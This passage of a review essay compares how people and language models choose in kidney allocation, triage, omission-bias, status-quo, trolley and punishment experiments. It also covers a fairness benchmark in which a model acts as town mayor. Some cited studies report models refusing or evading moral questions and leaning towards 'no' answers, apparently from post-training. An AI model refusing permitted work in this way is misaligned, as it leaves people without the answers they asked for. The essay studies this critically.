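A second experiment shows more clearly how people and models weigh attributes against one another. It uses eight patient profiles from a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues. Each patient is 30 or 70 years old, has one drink a month or five a day, and is either otherwise healthy or has skin cancer in remission. This gives 28 possible pairs. The study had 289 human participants, and each model went through the pairs 30 times. Dickerson and colleagues ranked the profiles by how often each was chosen.

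People and all nine models rank the two young light drinkers highest and the two old heavy drinkers lowest, but they differ on how to order the four patients in between.

| Place | People, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | Young, heavy drinker, healthy | Old, light drinker, healthy | Old, light drinker, healthy | Young, heavy drinker, healthy |
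| 4th | Old, light drinker, healthy | Young, heavy drinker, healthy | Old, light drinker, cancer | Young, heavy drinker, cancer |
| 5th | Young, heavy drinker, cancer | Old, light drinker, cancer | Young, heavy drinker, healthy | Old, light drinker, healthy |
| 6th | Old, light drinker, cancer | Young, heavy drinker, cancer | Young, heavy drinker, cancer | Old, light drinker, cancer |

People give age more weight than drinking, but they still rank a healthy old light drinker above a young heavy drinker who has had cancer. The DeepSeek models always favour the younger patient, and Llama and Gemini 2.0 Flash always favour the light drinker, whatever the other attributes are. Economists call such an ordering lexicographic because, as in alphabetical order, the second attribute matters only when the first is tied. A model with this ordering can match people's preferences on each attribute separately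 and still choose differently when two attributes conflict.

Some of these rankings depend on the format of the conversation. When the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, GPT-4o and Claude switched from putting drinking before age to putting age strictly before drinking. Llama and Gemini 1.5 Pro also chose whoever was labelled Patient A when deciding between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same health. These shifts are artefacts, since the patients hadn't changed. In the 14-pair experiment, presenting Patient B first changed Claude's preferred patient in five pairs, and asking the questions in a different order changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's in six. Almost all of the changes in that experiment occurred in pairs that differ in dependents, where the models' preferences were least settled.

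### Do these choices test efficiency against maximin?

Mostly they don't, because the two rules often recommend the same patient. Suppose that a kidney would let an 18-year-old live 20 more years and a 55-year-old 10 more, and that either would live one more year without it. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Treat the 18-year-old | Treat the 55-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Years left (younger, older) | 20, 1 | 1, 10 |
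| Age at death (younger, older) | 38, 56 | 19, 65 |

Treating the 18-year-old is more efficient, since the patients then have 21 years left between them instead of 11. Under maximin, the two choices tie if we count only the years ahead, because the untreated patient has one year left either way. But if we count whole lives, maximin also favours treating the 18-year-old, since the shorter life then lasts 38 years instead of 19. So someone who chooses the younger patient could be following either rule.

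The other two attributes are also ambiguous. A chooser may pass over heavy drinkers for efficiency, because a kidney might do them less good, or for a reason unrelated to efficiency, because they seem responsible for their illness. Favouring a parent increases total benefit if the children's benefit counts, but it also protects children who would otherwise be among the worst-off.

A proper test would need one patient who is sicker and another who would gain more from treatment. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, a paper on medical ethics, discusses how a "sickest first" principle conflicts with treating patients who have a better prognosis. None of the 14 pairs includes a patient who is sicker than the other. The cancer profiles come closer to such a test. When patients have the same age and drinking habits, people and all nine models rank the otherwise healthy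 patient above the one with cancer in remission, which suggests that they give more weight to the likely benefit than to the greater misfortune. But the patient in remission is not acutely ill, and both patients have the same outlook without a kidney.

The cases in a 2024 study by Boerstler and colleagues are the most relevant because they state how many years each patient would gain. One set also gives each patient's time on the waiting list, elderly dependents, weight and likely working hours after the transplant. Another gives serious crimes, child dependents and drinking. Dickerson and colleagues compared 30 answers per model with those of 150 people. When one patient was better on every attribute, more than 90% of people typically agreed on whom to treat, and the models agreed with them. In the controversial pairs, most models often chose the patient most people rejected. They gave more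 weight than people did to years gained and working hours, and less to waiting time and obesity.

This is evidence that the models lean further towards efficiency than people do. It is not evidence about maximin, since waiting time measures how long someone has queued, not how ill they are. The weight people give to waiting time may also vary between settings, since respondents in the Rutgers scenarios favoured candidates who had joined the list recently. The models made all their choices in one setting, so the results indicate how strongly they favour efficiency there but can't show whether that changes between settings.

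### Models rarely vary or hesitate

Across the 14 pairs, 17.31% of people's answers went against the majority choice. The published figures for the models range from 0.24% for Llama to 6.19% for Claude. Each model gave 840 answers, so this amounts to 2 departures for Llama and 52 for Claude. (GPT-4o's published figure, 2.98%, seems to be a mistake, as its results for the individual pairs imply about 0.1%.)

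These percentages measure how often each model departed from its own usual answer, not from the human majority. Claude usually chose the patient with fewer dependents, whereas most people preferred the other patient, but those choices still count as majority answers here. The percentages therefore show that the models are consistent, not that they agree with people. The human figure also includes disagreement between people, which repeated runs of one model do not measure.

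Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison on practical grounds. An organisation that used a model would consult the same one repeatedly, so it matters whether the model's answers are distributed like the public's. This is a reasonable concern about deployment, because consulting one model a hundred times would hide a disagreement that asking a hundred people would reveal. But the comparison doesn't show whether the model is more certain than any one person.

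Temperature doesn't seem to explain the consistency. Six models appear to reverse their choices in the same two pairs at temperatures of 0 and 2, but the reversals go in the same direction at both temperatures. Swapping the two rows in the published results would remove the reversals, so a labelling mistake is a more likely cause than temperature.

The researchers then added a third option, "Flip a coin". People chose it at a broadly similar rate across the pairs, while most models almost never chose it. Claude chose it more often than the other models, but substantially less often than people did. Replacing this option with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" changed the rate for some models, but it remained low.

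A model's choice of the coin does not necessarily show indecision. When each question was asked in a new conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the coin every time for two pairs of patients who differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek V3 and Llama did so for one. A person who chooses the coin may be undecided, want the patients to have equal chances, or want to avoid responsibility. In Fetzer's article, Hosseini suggests that the motive is to avoid responsibility, which would fit the earlier experiments in which people discarded a reward to avoid choosing between two deserving recipients.

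### How well could any model match people?

Since 17.31% of human answers go against the majority, a model that always gave the majority's choice would agree with 82.69% of individual answers, the highest rate possible for a model that gives one fixed answer per pair. A model that reproduced the human split would score lower. For example, if 83% of people choose Patient A and the model does so in 83% of its runs, a randomly chosen person and a randomly chosen run agree with probability 0.83² + 0.17², or 72%. Scoring models by their agreement with individual answers therefore favors models that vary less than people do.

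People also hesitate, and some reverse their answers when they see the same kidney question again. Boerstler and colleagues designed their pairs to test this instability and collected answers over several sessions. A model can't be expected to predict a choice that the person would later reverse. Instability also makes human shifts look smaller. If people reversed 10% of their answers at random, a true shift of 30 percentage points would appear as 24, and a model with the same true shift and no reversals would seem to shift more than people do.

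Still, people's kidney choices are far from random. McElfresh and colleagues had collected 40 choices from each of 132 people. For each person, Dickerson and colleagues fitted a small neural network to 20 of those choices, and it predicted 82% of the other 20. They also put the same 20 examples into the prompts of eight language models and asked them to answer as that person would. The language models predicted between 51% and 64%, when guessing would give about 50%. Human instability therefore can't account for most of the models' errors in this test, because a much simpler program could find a pattern in the same answers. (Further training on human choices did bring some smaller language models closer to people.)

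### Equal chances when patients differ only in blame

Newer models do randomise in a different kind of kidney case. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, most from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran seven both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 configurations in total. Each configuration had ten separate sessions per condition. The human answers come from a 2024 study by Chan and colleagues.

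In the allocation scenario, two patients are identical except that Patient B drank heavily, smoked or abused drugs, which can contribute to kidney failure. B has since stopped, and B's doctor expects B to recover as well and live as long as Patient A. The respondent can give the kidney to A, give it to B or decide randomly.

Most people (67.6%) gave the kidney to Patient A, 3.2% gave it to Patient B, and 29% decided randomly. The models decided randomly in 82.6% of their answers. Configurations with extended reasoning chose Patient A 9.4% of the time, compared with 24.7% for the others. Llama 4 Scout, however, chose Patient A almost exclusively and never decided randomly. GPT-5.4-mini was closest to people overall, but it gave the kidney to Patient B in about a fifth of its answers.

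All three options have the same expected total benefit, because both patients would gain equally from treatment. Deciding randomly is the most equal option because it gives each patient a 50% chance, and it also maximises the lower of the two patients' chances. The models therefore favoured equality in a case where it didn't reduce the total, as with an even split in a plain dictator game. People gave up equal chances to favour the patient they considered less to blame. This is a clear difference in values, but it doesn't show whether a model would still choose equal chances if one patient stood to gain more years of life.

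The models in the earlier kidney study rarely chose a coin toss, which seems to contradict this result. Hosseini and colleagues explain that the patients there differed in age, health or dependents, which many people accept as reasons for choosing between them, while in the new scenario they differ only in past behaviour. They also tested different wordings of the third option on five of the models, which chose "decide randomly" in 79.3% of answers, "flip a coin" in 73.5% and "decline to choose" in 59.1%. The word "coin" therefore doesn't explain why the earlier models rarely chose that option. But Llama 3.3 70B is the only model in both studies, so some of the contrast may be due to newer models.

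The two sets of results are roughly compatible with a single fixed rule of treating whoever would benefit more and randomising if the benefits are equal. A model following this rule would look efficient in one study and egalitarian in the other without switching principles. The rule would have to count benefits to the patients' children, since the earlier models rarely chose to flip a coin even when the patients differed only in dependents.

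### The same models follow one human shift and miss another

Hosseini and colleagues also asked people and models to rate Patient B's responsibility on a five-point scale. In one scenario, the researchers varied whether B had stopped or continued the harmful behaviour after the diagnosis. When B had stopped, ratings of B's responsibility for not being selected were 0.79 points lower among people and 0.89 points lower among models. Ratings of B's responsibility for the organ failure itself were 0.33 points lower among people and 0.46 points lower among models. On average, the models' ratings changed similarly to people's, although some individual models' ratings changed too much.

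In the allocation scenario, the researchers varied whether the patients could have known about the health risk. People's average ratings of B's responsibility and fault differed by no more than 0.61 points on a seven-point scale across the three conditions, and Chan and colleagues reported no significant differences. The models' ratings of B's responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.07 when the patients had known about the risk to 2.08 when they had no easy access to the information, and the share of answers giving the kidney to Patient A fell from 24.2% to 7.5%. This shift follows a feature that many ethicists would regard as relevant, unlike a shift caused by the order of the options, but it does not reproduce human behavior, since people's ratings hardly changed.

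These ratings also complicate the paper's main claim that models agree with people about responsibility but do not act on it. Averaged over the three conditions of the allocation scenario, the models rated B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 3.89, well below people's 5.17. The claim is best supported in the condition where the patients had known about the risk. The models' average there was 5.07, close to people's overall average, yet they gave Patient A the kidney in only about a quarter of answers. The models also rated deciding on the basis of B's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.61 compared with 3.90 on the seven-point scale.

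Extended reasoning made the difference in allocations slightly larger. Across the seven models that could run with and without it, random allocation rose from 81.5% to 88.0% when it was on, mostly because of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. This counts against the idea that the models randomise because they haven't reasoned about the problem.

Hosseini and colleagues also examined 450 written explanations and reasoning traces from five configurations. In 279 of them, the model rated B as highly responsible and still randomised, and 97% of these acknowledged B's responsibility and then appealed to fairness. The researchers caution that they sorted the explanations with a simple keyword search. We would also expect almost any justification of a random choice to appeal to fairness, whatever led to the choice.

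Conversation history explains part of the preference for randomising. When the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, random allocation fell from 83% to 64%, though it remained the most common choice. In longer conversations, a model's earlier answers may make it more likely to give the same answer again.

Hosseini and colleagues came closer to testing efficiency when they repeated the experiment with lung cancer treatment and hip replacement, using only smoking as the harmful behaviour. Smoking does not cause the hip disease in their scenario, but it raises the risk of infection and poor healing after surgery, so the non-smoker can expect to benefit more. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning randomised in every kidney and lung cancer case but chose the non-smoker in 85% of hip cases. For DeepSeek V4 Pro without extended reasoning, the rate rose from 33% in the kidney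 cases to 73% in the hip cases. These two configurations seem to have responded to the expected benefit, but the difference across all models was not significant, and the researchers had no human answers to these versions.

### Triage, intensive care and disasters

Disaster triage, where crisis rules apply, would be a natural place to look for switching. Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2025), in *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark*, tested six models on mass-casualty problems written by healthcare professionals. An earlier version, *TRIAGE* (2024), reports that more capable models generally did better and that open-source models made more morally serious errors. Hostile prompts lowered scores, but not to the level of random guessing.

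Such scores measure whether a model gives the answer that professionals regard as correct. A model can score well by recalling a protocol, so the scores don't show which rule it would follow if it hadn't been trained on how triage works. Every case is also set in a disaster, with no everyday version for comparison.

In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, people and models rated three responses to the same intensive-care dilemma: using one patient's organs to save others, moving badly injured patients into intensive care, and doing nothing. Both gave low ratings to taking the organs and to doing nothing, and the models were stricter than people about taking the organs. But everyone saw the same emergency, so the study doesn't test whether people or models switch between efficiency and equity when the situation changes. People may also object to taking organs because it violates someone's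 body, whatever they think about maximizing total benefit or helping the worst-off.

Larger samples don't solve this problem. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) collected 30,618 choices from a GPT-5 chat model across seven clinical scenarios. They varied eight demographic and social attributes while keeping need, prognosis and expected benefit the same. This is a good way to detect favouritism, and their analysis separates it from a preference for the first or second patient. But because the patients never differed in need or benefit, the model never had to choose between efficiency and priority for the sickest.

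No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied scarcity or crisis conditions for both people and models. Researchers could do so by giving both the earlier ventilator example, in which the frailer patient gains less, described once as an ordinary shortage and once as a disaster.

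## Rewording the same choice

A researcher can test for amplification directly by keeping every outcome fixed, changing only the wording, and comparing how much people's and models' choices shift. Few such experiments involve dividing scarce resources. Most use moral dilemmas, so they can show whether models exaggerate people's responses to wording in general, but they provide only indirect evidence about switching between efficiency and equity.

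### Acting and doing nothing

People tend to judge harm they cause by acting more harshly than the same harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people and models on 22 dilemmas in a first study with 285 participants, and reported a second study with 474. Some dilemmas were about helping others, and some pitted a moral rule against a better overall outcome. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

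Helping someone can require either action or inaction. Suppose your roommate is upset and you have a work call. If you are already on the call, helping means leaving it. If you are sitting with your roommate and the call hasn't started, helping means staying with them. 404 Media reports that in the helping dilemmas, people chose the altruistic option around half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

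The models therefore shifted by almost 50 percentage points on questions where people hardly shifted at all, so they were not amplifying a human shift. The study also found that the models were more altruistic than people in such dilemmas, but all of the extra altruism came from cases where being altruistic required no action.

The dilemmas about moral rules fit the definition of amplification better. People often prefer inaction in such cases, and Cheung and colleagues found that the models preferred it more strongly. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the models did so whether or not acting would break a rule, so they weren't simply being strict about rules.

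### Answering "no" to a question and to its opposite

Cheung and colleagues also reversed the question without changing the situation. For example, someone on a call can ask whether to leave and help, or whether to stay on the call instead of helping, so "no" means staying in the first version and leaving in the second. In a test based on everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between a question and its reverse, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. In the moral dilemmas, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no". The researchers suspect that this tendency comes from post-training.

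Four questions about one situation show how the two effects differ. A deer is badly injured, and a friend can euthanise it to end its suffering. The situation and two of the questions come from *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026). The last three columns show how three kinds of chooser would answer.

| What happens by default | Question | Favours euthanasia | Prefers not to act | Prefers "no" |
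|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend waits | Will you have your friend euthanise the deer? | Yes | No | No |
| The friend waits | Will you leave the deer alive? | No | Yes | No |
| The friend goes ahead | Will you stop your friend? | No | No | No |
| The friend goes ahead | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | Yes | No |

A chooser who prefers not to act lets the deer live in the first two rows and lets it die in the last two. This may be a bias, but it is also close to a view many people hold on reflection, that causing a death is worse than allowing one. A chooser who prefers "no" decides against euthanasia in the first row and for it in the second, although the deer, the friend and the available actions are the same. No moral view supports that pair of answers, so this shift is an artefact, and people show little sign of it.

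Other superficial features have similar effects. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)".

Lee and colleagues have since tested omission bias on a larger scale. Their benchmark, OMIT, has 218 scenarios, each in two versions that correspond to the first and third rows of the table. Cheung and colleagues had only 13 such pairs. Lee and colleagues counted a model as showing omission bias in a scenario only if it chose inaction in both versions. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each of eight models gave each pattern of answers.

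| | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |

Answering every question by coin toss would produce "no" to both versions a quarter of the time and make the two columns equal, so we need to compare the columns to detect a preference. For most of the models, the first column is far larger than the second, so they have a preference. Gemini 2.0 Flash is the exception, since it chose action in both versions more often than inaction in both. In each of the three families with two sizes of model, the larger model was more consistent.

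The rates also depend on how Lee and colleagues chose their scenarios. They had a model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher and kept the scenarios in which at least two consistently chose opposite outcomes. The average rate of "no" to both was about 30% in the scenarios they kept and about 12% in a random sample of those they discarded. The models thus preferred inaction mainly when the choice was hard, which is plausibly true of people as well.

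OMIT can't separate the two effects that Cheung and colleagues found. In both versions, "no" is the answer that involves doing nothing, so a model that merely tends to answer "no" will appear to have omission bias. Adding the second and fourth questions from the deer example would solve this. Without human answers to the same 218 pairs, we also can't tell from the rates whether the models exaggerate a human tendency or share it.

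### Policies that already exist

The same difficulty affects *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a study by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo, published in *Environmental Research Communications*. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), the researchers wrote 24 scenarios about policy trade-offs and varied the size of each trade-off from 1 to 100 percent in whole-number steps. They presented each version once as a new policy and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots.

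In one example, a political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the staffer asks whether to repeal an existing pause, the same chatbot advises keeping it. Across all the scenarios, the chatbots recommended keeping about 70% of existing policies and adopting 34% of new ones.

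Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) describes the chatbots as 7.5 times more likely to recommend staying the course, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The average of 70% is only about twice the average of 34%, and the odds ratio between them is (0.70/0.30) ÷ (0.34/0.66), or 4.5. The published figure is probably higher because it comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between scenarios and chatbots. Accounting for that variation makes the effect of the same change in wording look larger, just as a smaller spread does.

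Anthropocene Magazine also gives sample wordings about whether to "implement a new policy" or "repeal a policy". A chatbot that answered "no" to both would favour the status quo every time, so part of this shift may again come from the habit of answering "no". Another part may be reasonable, because an existing policy has presumably survived some scrutiny, and repealing it has drawbacks that the prompt leaves out.

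The scenarios set emissions cuts against equality, animal welfare, biodiversity and consumer freedom. Including equality makes the study slightly closer to allocation than the others, but the published summaries average over all four topics. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. Later models also seem to be easily swayed outside moral questions. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes a test of 14 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, in a game about finding the most valuable basket of hidden prizes.

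### Trolleys and moral theories

In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the trolley's path. Both actions sacrifice one person to save five, but people typically accept pulling the lever much more readily than pushing the man. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the advice of GPT-4o and o1-mini across 1,000 requests for each dilemma.

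| | "Yes" to the lever | "Yes" to pushing | Shift | Shift among clear "yes" or "no" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.5% | 0% | 41.5 points | 57.5 points |
| o1-mini | 99.2% | 40.1% | 59.1 points | 32.6 points |

We calculated the final column from the figures in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, leaving out evasive answers and refusals, which made up 28% of GPT-4o's responses to the lever and 41% of o1-mini's to the push. o1-mini shifts more than GPT-4o if we count every response, but less if we count only clear answers. If researchers force people to choose but let models decline, whether they find amplification could depend on how they treat the refusals.

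In *Human Realignment* (2025), Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim used trolley problems and similar dilemmas to ask whether language models could advise judges. They found that GPT models' decisions differed markedly from people's, then tried to correct this by telling the models which moral theory to apply. The results varied widely by model, according to the abstract of the 2026 journal version, which is reprinted in Roth's *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026). GPT-4 was utilitarian and practically ignored an instruction to decide by moral duties. o3-mini followed that instruction but did not balance duties against consequences when told to. GPT-3.5 responded to guidance but often refused to decide.

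Among four models from other companies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to the instructions. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo were strongly utilitarian and responded little to the instructions. An explicit instruction tests obedience more than sensitivity to context, but o3-mini's behaviour is relevant to switching. People who weigh several principles against each other can shift partway between them when the setting changes, but a model that can apply either principle and not a mixture can only switch completely or not at all.

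### Punishing an unequal split

An experiment that increases inequality in small steps can show whether a model reacts to how large the inequality is or only to whether there is any. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) did this with a punishment game. One player divides 30 points between herself and a recipient. An observer who has 10 points sees the split and can give up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The study compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated participants, each with a persona, run on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

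People punished more often as the split became more unequal and less often as punishing became more expensive. The models punished much more often at the smallest unequal split (16 and 14) than at an even one (15 and 15), but their rate then stayed roughly flat up to 20 and 10. They also punished more often than people overall and responded less to the cost. GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost rose. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded more to the cost than the other two did.

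Whether the models look over-sensitive to inequality depends on which splits we compare. Their behaviour changed more than people's did between 15:15 and 16:14, but it hardly changed between 16:14 and 20:10, while people's behaviour kept changing.

This task involves costly punishment rather than allocation. Suppose the split is 16 and 14 and punishing costs 3 points. The three players have 16, 14 and 10 points if the observer accepts the split, and 0, 14 and 7 if the observer punishes. Punishing cuts the total from 40 to 21, widens the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs from 6 to 14, and reduces the lowest payoff from 10 to 0. Accepting is therefore better by the standards of efficiency, equality and maximin. Even when the split is 20 and 10 and punishment is free, punishing leaves the gap at 10 and takes 20 points off the total.

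An observer who punishes is therefore enforcing a norm against somebody who broke it. We can infer that these models treat even a slight departure from equal shares as a violation when somebody else chose it, but not that they would give up part of the total for equality when dividing things themselves. They might not, since the newer models in the price-of-giving tests put almost no weight on equality.

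Liu and colleagues also found that asking people and models to report their emotions before deciding made them more likely to punish. This is a context effect in the strict sense, because the payoffs did not change. The effect was larger in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in humans, and about the same in o3-mini as in humans.

### Would steadier people look like these models?

The models may be no more sensitive to rewording than people are. Their answers may just vary less, and by the earlier formula, lower variation alone can enlarge a shift.

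The reply is right that the models' decisions vary less than people's. In the punishment game, a statistical program given the split, the cost and the reported emotions predicted 77% of people's decisions and between 88% and 99% of the models' decisions. But low variety doesn't always enlarge differences. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) reports that models shrink the differences between groups, predicting that less-concerned groups are more concerned than they are and that more-concerned groups are less concerned than they are.

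The reply could be right about the size of the habit of answering "no". If answers centred on 50%, the human gap of 4.6 points would correspond to a change in leaning of 0.115 standard deviations, and the models' gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points would correspond to changes of 0.25 to 0.87. Models with between a half and an eighth of the human spread would show those gaps with no extra sensitivity, provided that the human gap also leans towards "no". The shift would still be an artefact, because giving a meaningless response more consistently doesn't make it meaningful.

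The helping dilemmas are much harder to explain in this way. If people split evenly whether or not helping requires action, steadier people would also split evenly. "Around half" could include a small shift, say from 50% to 53%, but the models would need about one thirty-second of the human spread to turn that into a shift to 99.25%. The dilemmas also probably differ from one another. In those where most people decline to help, steadier people would decline almost every time, so the total could not reach 99.25%.

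The punishment game is another test because it varies the inequality in steps. In the invented example below, punishing becomes steadily more attractive as the split becomes less equal. The second chooser has a fifth of the first's spread but is otherwise the same.

| Split | Punishes, ordinary spread | Punishes, one fifth of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 15:15 | 11% | 0% |
| 16:14 | 23% | 0% |
| 17:13 | 40% | 11% |
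| 18:12 | 60% | 89% |
| 19:11 | 77% | 100% |
| 20:10 | 89% | 100% |

Less spread makes the rise steeper, but the jump still comes where the first chooser is evenly divided, between 17:13 and 18:12. The real models jumped at 16:14. Low spread alone could produce this only if people were already close to evenly divided at 16:14. If they weren't, the models also tolerate less inequality than people do. A change in spread also can't explain why GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost rose.

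The sceptic's reply applies more strongly to the effect of reporting emotions, because Liu and colleagues measured it in log odds, which grow when responses scatter less. A similar caution applies to GPT-4o's tendency to judge people's character from their faces. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o showed this tendency more strongly than people did, both on nine-point rating scales and in choices between two options. The two-option format therefore can't fully explain the difference, but an effect size on a rating scale can still be large because the ratings hardly vary.

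The climate study's design avoids much of the problem. Suppose a chatbot recommends a policy as long as its cost is below some limit. Because the prompts cover every percentage from 1 to 100, the share of prompts in which it recommends the policy roughly equals that limit. If its answers vary near the limit, some just below it become refusals and about as many just above it become approvals, so the average barely moves. On this assumption, the limit is about 34% for new policies and 70% for existing ones, and that difference doesn't depend on how much the answers vary. Giving people the same prompts would show whether their limits differ by less.

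### Rewording an allocation

Most of this evidence concerns helping, killing, punishing or keeping a policy. Fewer experiments reword an allocation, and most of those lack human answers to every version. In the division problems, models moved towards the largest total when the prompt no longer asked for the fairest division, but stories about heirlooms or machines made almost no difference.

Two of the four scenarios in *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) are budget decisions. In one, a hospital director funds palliative care for ten terminally ill children instead of a screening clinic that would save 50 adults a year. In the other, a library manager can expand busy branches or spread the money across smaller ones. The researchers added to each prompt a sentence that appealed to duty, consequences or character, with three versions of each appeal, and then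 asked whether "this" was morally correct. They translated the answers of three small models (Mistral 7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B) into formal logic and counted how many pairs of answers contradicted each other.

For the hospital, 6 of the 27 pairs were contradictory, five of them from Llama and none from GPT-OSS. When prompts appealed to character, Llama's answers varied with the virtue the prompt emphasised. For the library, 1 of the 27 pairs was contradictory. The 78% contradiction rate in the paper's abstract comes from a dilemma about lying to a mother with dementia, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted.

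The contradiction in the library case is mild. When the prompt included praise for supporting small rural branches, Llama's answer described that choice as morally correct. When the prompt included a warning that an even split would overwhelm the busy branches, Llama's answer was that favouring them could be justified, but it still recommended equal access. The researchers counted this as a contradiction because the first answer made equal access an obligation and the second permitted an exception.

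The prompts also differed in their factual claims. According to the first, small branches would gain more from the money than busy ones, and according to the second, spreading it evenly would reduce total library use. Someone who always favoured the largest total could reasonably support the small branches in the first case and the busy ones in the second. The hospital scenario comes closer to a real conflict between the total and the worst-off, because it specifies that 50 people would live each year if the clinic got the money. To use it as a test of switching, a researcher would have to keep those numbers, replace the added arguments with neutral descriptions of the setting, and give every version to people as well as models.

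## Repeated allocation by model agents

A model that allocates over many rounds and sees the results can let one recipient's advantage grow or make up for it later, so whether a round is fair depends on the rounds before it. In *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), models assigned a company's tasks to workers in this way. Larger tasks pay the worker more, and some workers earn the company more per unit of work than others. The table shows the first two rounds of a sample record.

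| Worker | Revenue per unit of work | Pay after round 1 | Task in round 2 | Pay after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | $7 | $11 | 94 | $105 |
| W2 | $19 | $51 | 85 | $136 |
| W3 | $13 | $74 | 6 | $80 |
| W4 | $1 | $79 | 5 | $84 |

In round 2, the two lowest earners get the two large tasks. The gap between the best-paid and worst-paid worker falls from $68 to $56, the smallest possible with those four tasks. Giving the larger tasks to the more productive workers would have brought in $2,938 that round instead of $2,356.

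The efficient assignment follows the same pattern every round, but the equal one depends on what everyone has earned so far. Repetition still makes equality easier to reach than in the one-shot division problems, where models often failed to find the equal division. Over several rounds, a model can approach equality gradually by giving the largest task to whoever has earned least.

### The Gini coefficient

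The gap between top and bottom describes four workers reasonably well, but with 12 recipients it leaves out the ten in between. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. It is the sum of the absolute differences between all pairs of recipients, counting each pair in both orders, divided by 2 × n² × mean, where n is the number of recipients.

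Suppose four recipients have received 10, 6, 3 and 1 tasks. The six pairwise differences are 4, 7, 9, 3, 5 and 2, which sum to 30, or 60 counting both orders. The mean is 5, so the Gini coefficient is 60 / (2 × 16 × 5), or 0.375. If the next 20 tasks all go to the three recipients who are behind, the four can all end up with 10 and the coefficient falls to 0. If the next 20 tasks repeat the original pattern, the counts become 20, 12, 6 and 2. The coefficient stays at 0.375, although the gap between the highest and lowest counts doubles from 9 to 18.

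Shi and colleagues subtract the coefficient from 1 and call the result fairness. When some recipients share everything evenly and the rest get nothing, this score equals the proportion who get a share. With 12 recipients, a score of 0.5 is therefore as unequal as dividing the work evenly among six people and leaving out the other six.

### Running a small town

Shi and colleagues prompt the model to act as the mayor of a small town, who has to assign each task in a project to one of 12 members. The chosen member earns a commission whether or not they succeed, and if they fail, the mayor can give the task to somebody else. The members are smaller language models, and the tasks are mathematics problems and questions that require combining facts from several sources.

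Each of the 63 sequences contains 50 tasks on which the same members tend to do well, which gives the mayor a constant incentive to favour them. After every assignment, the mayor sees each member's record, the overall return and the Gini coefficient. The return is the number of tasks solved divided by their cost, which depends on the length of the members' answers and how fast each member produces text. The overall score is fairness multiplied by return.

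Shi and colleagues tested 20 models dating from March to September 2025. The table shows five of them, including the best and the worst, and three simple rules that the researchers ran for comparison. The figures come from the October 2025 preprint.

| Allocator | Fairness | Return | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.637 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
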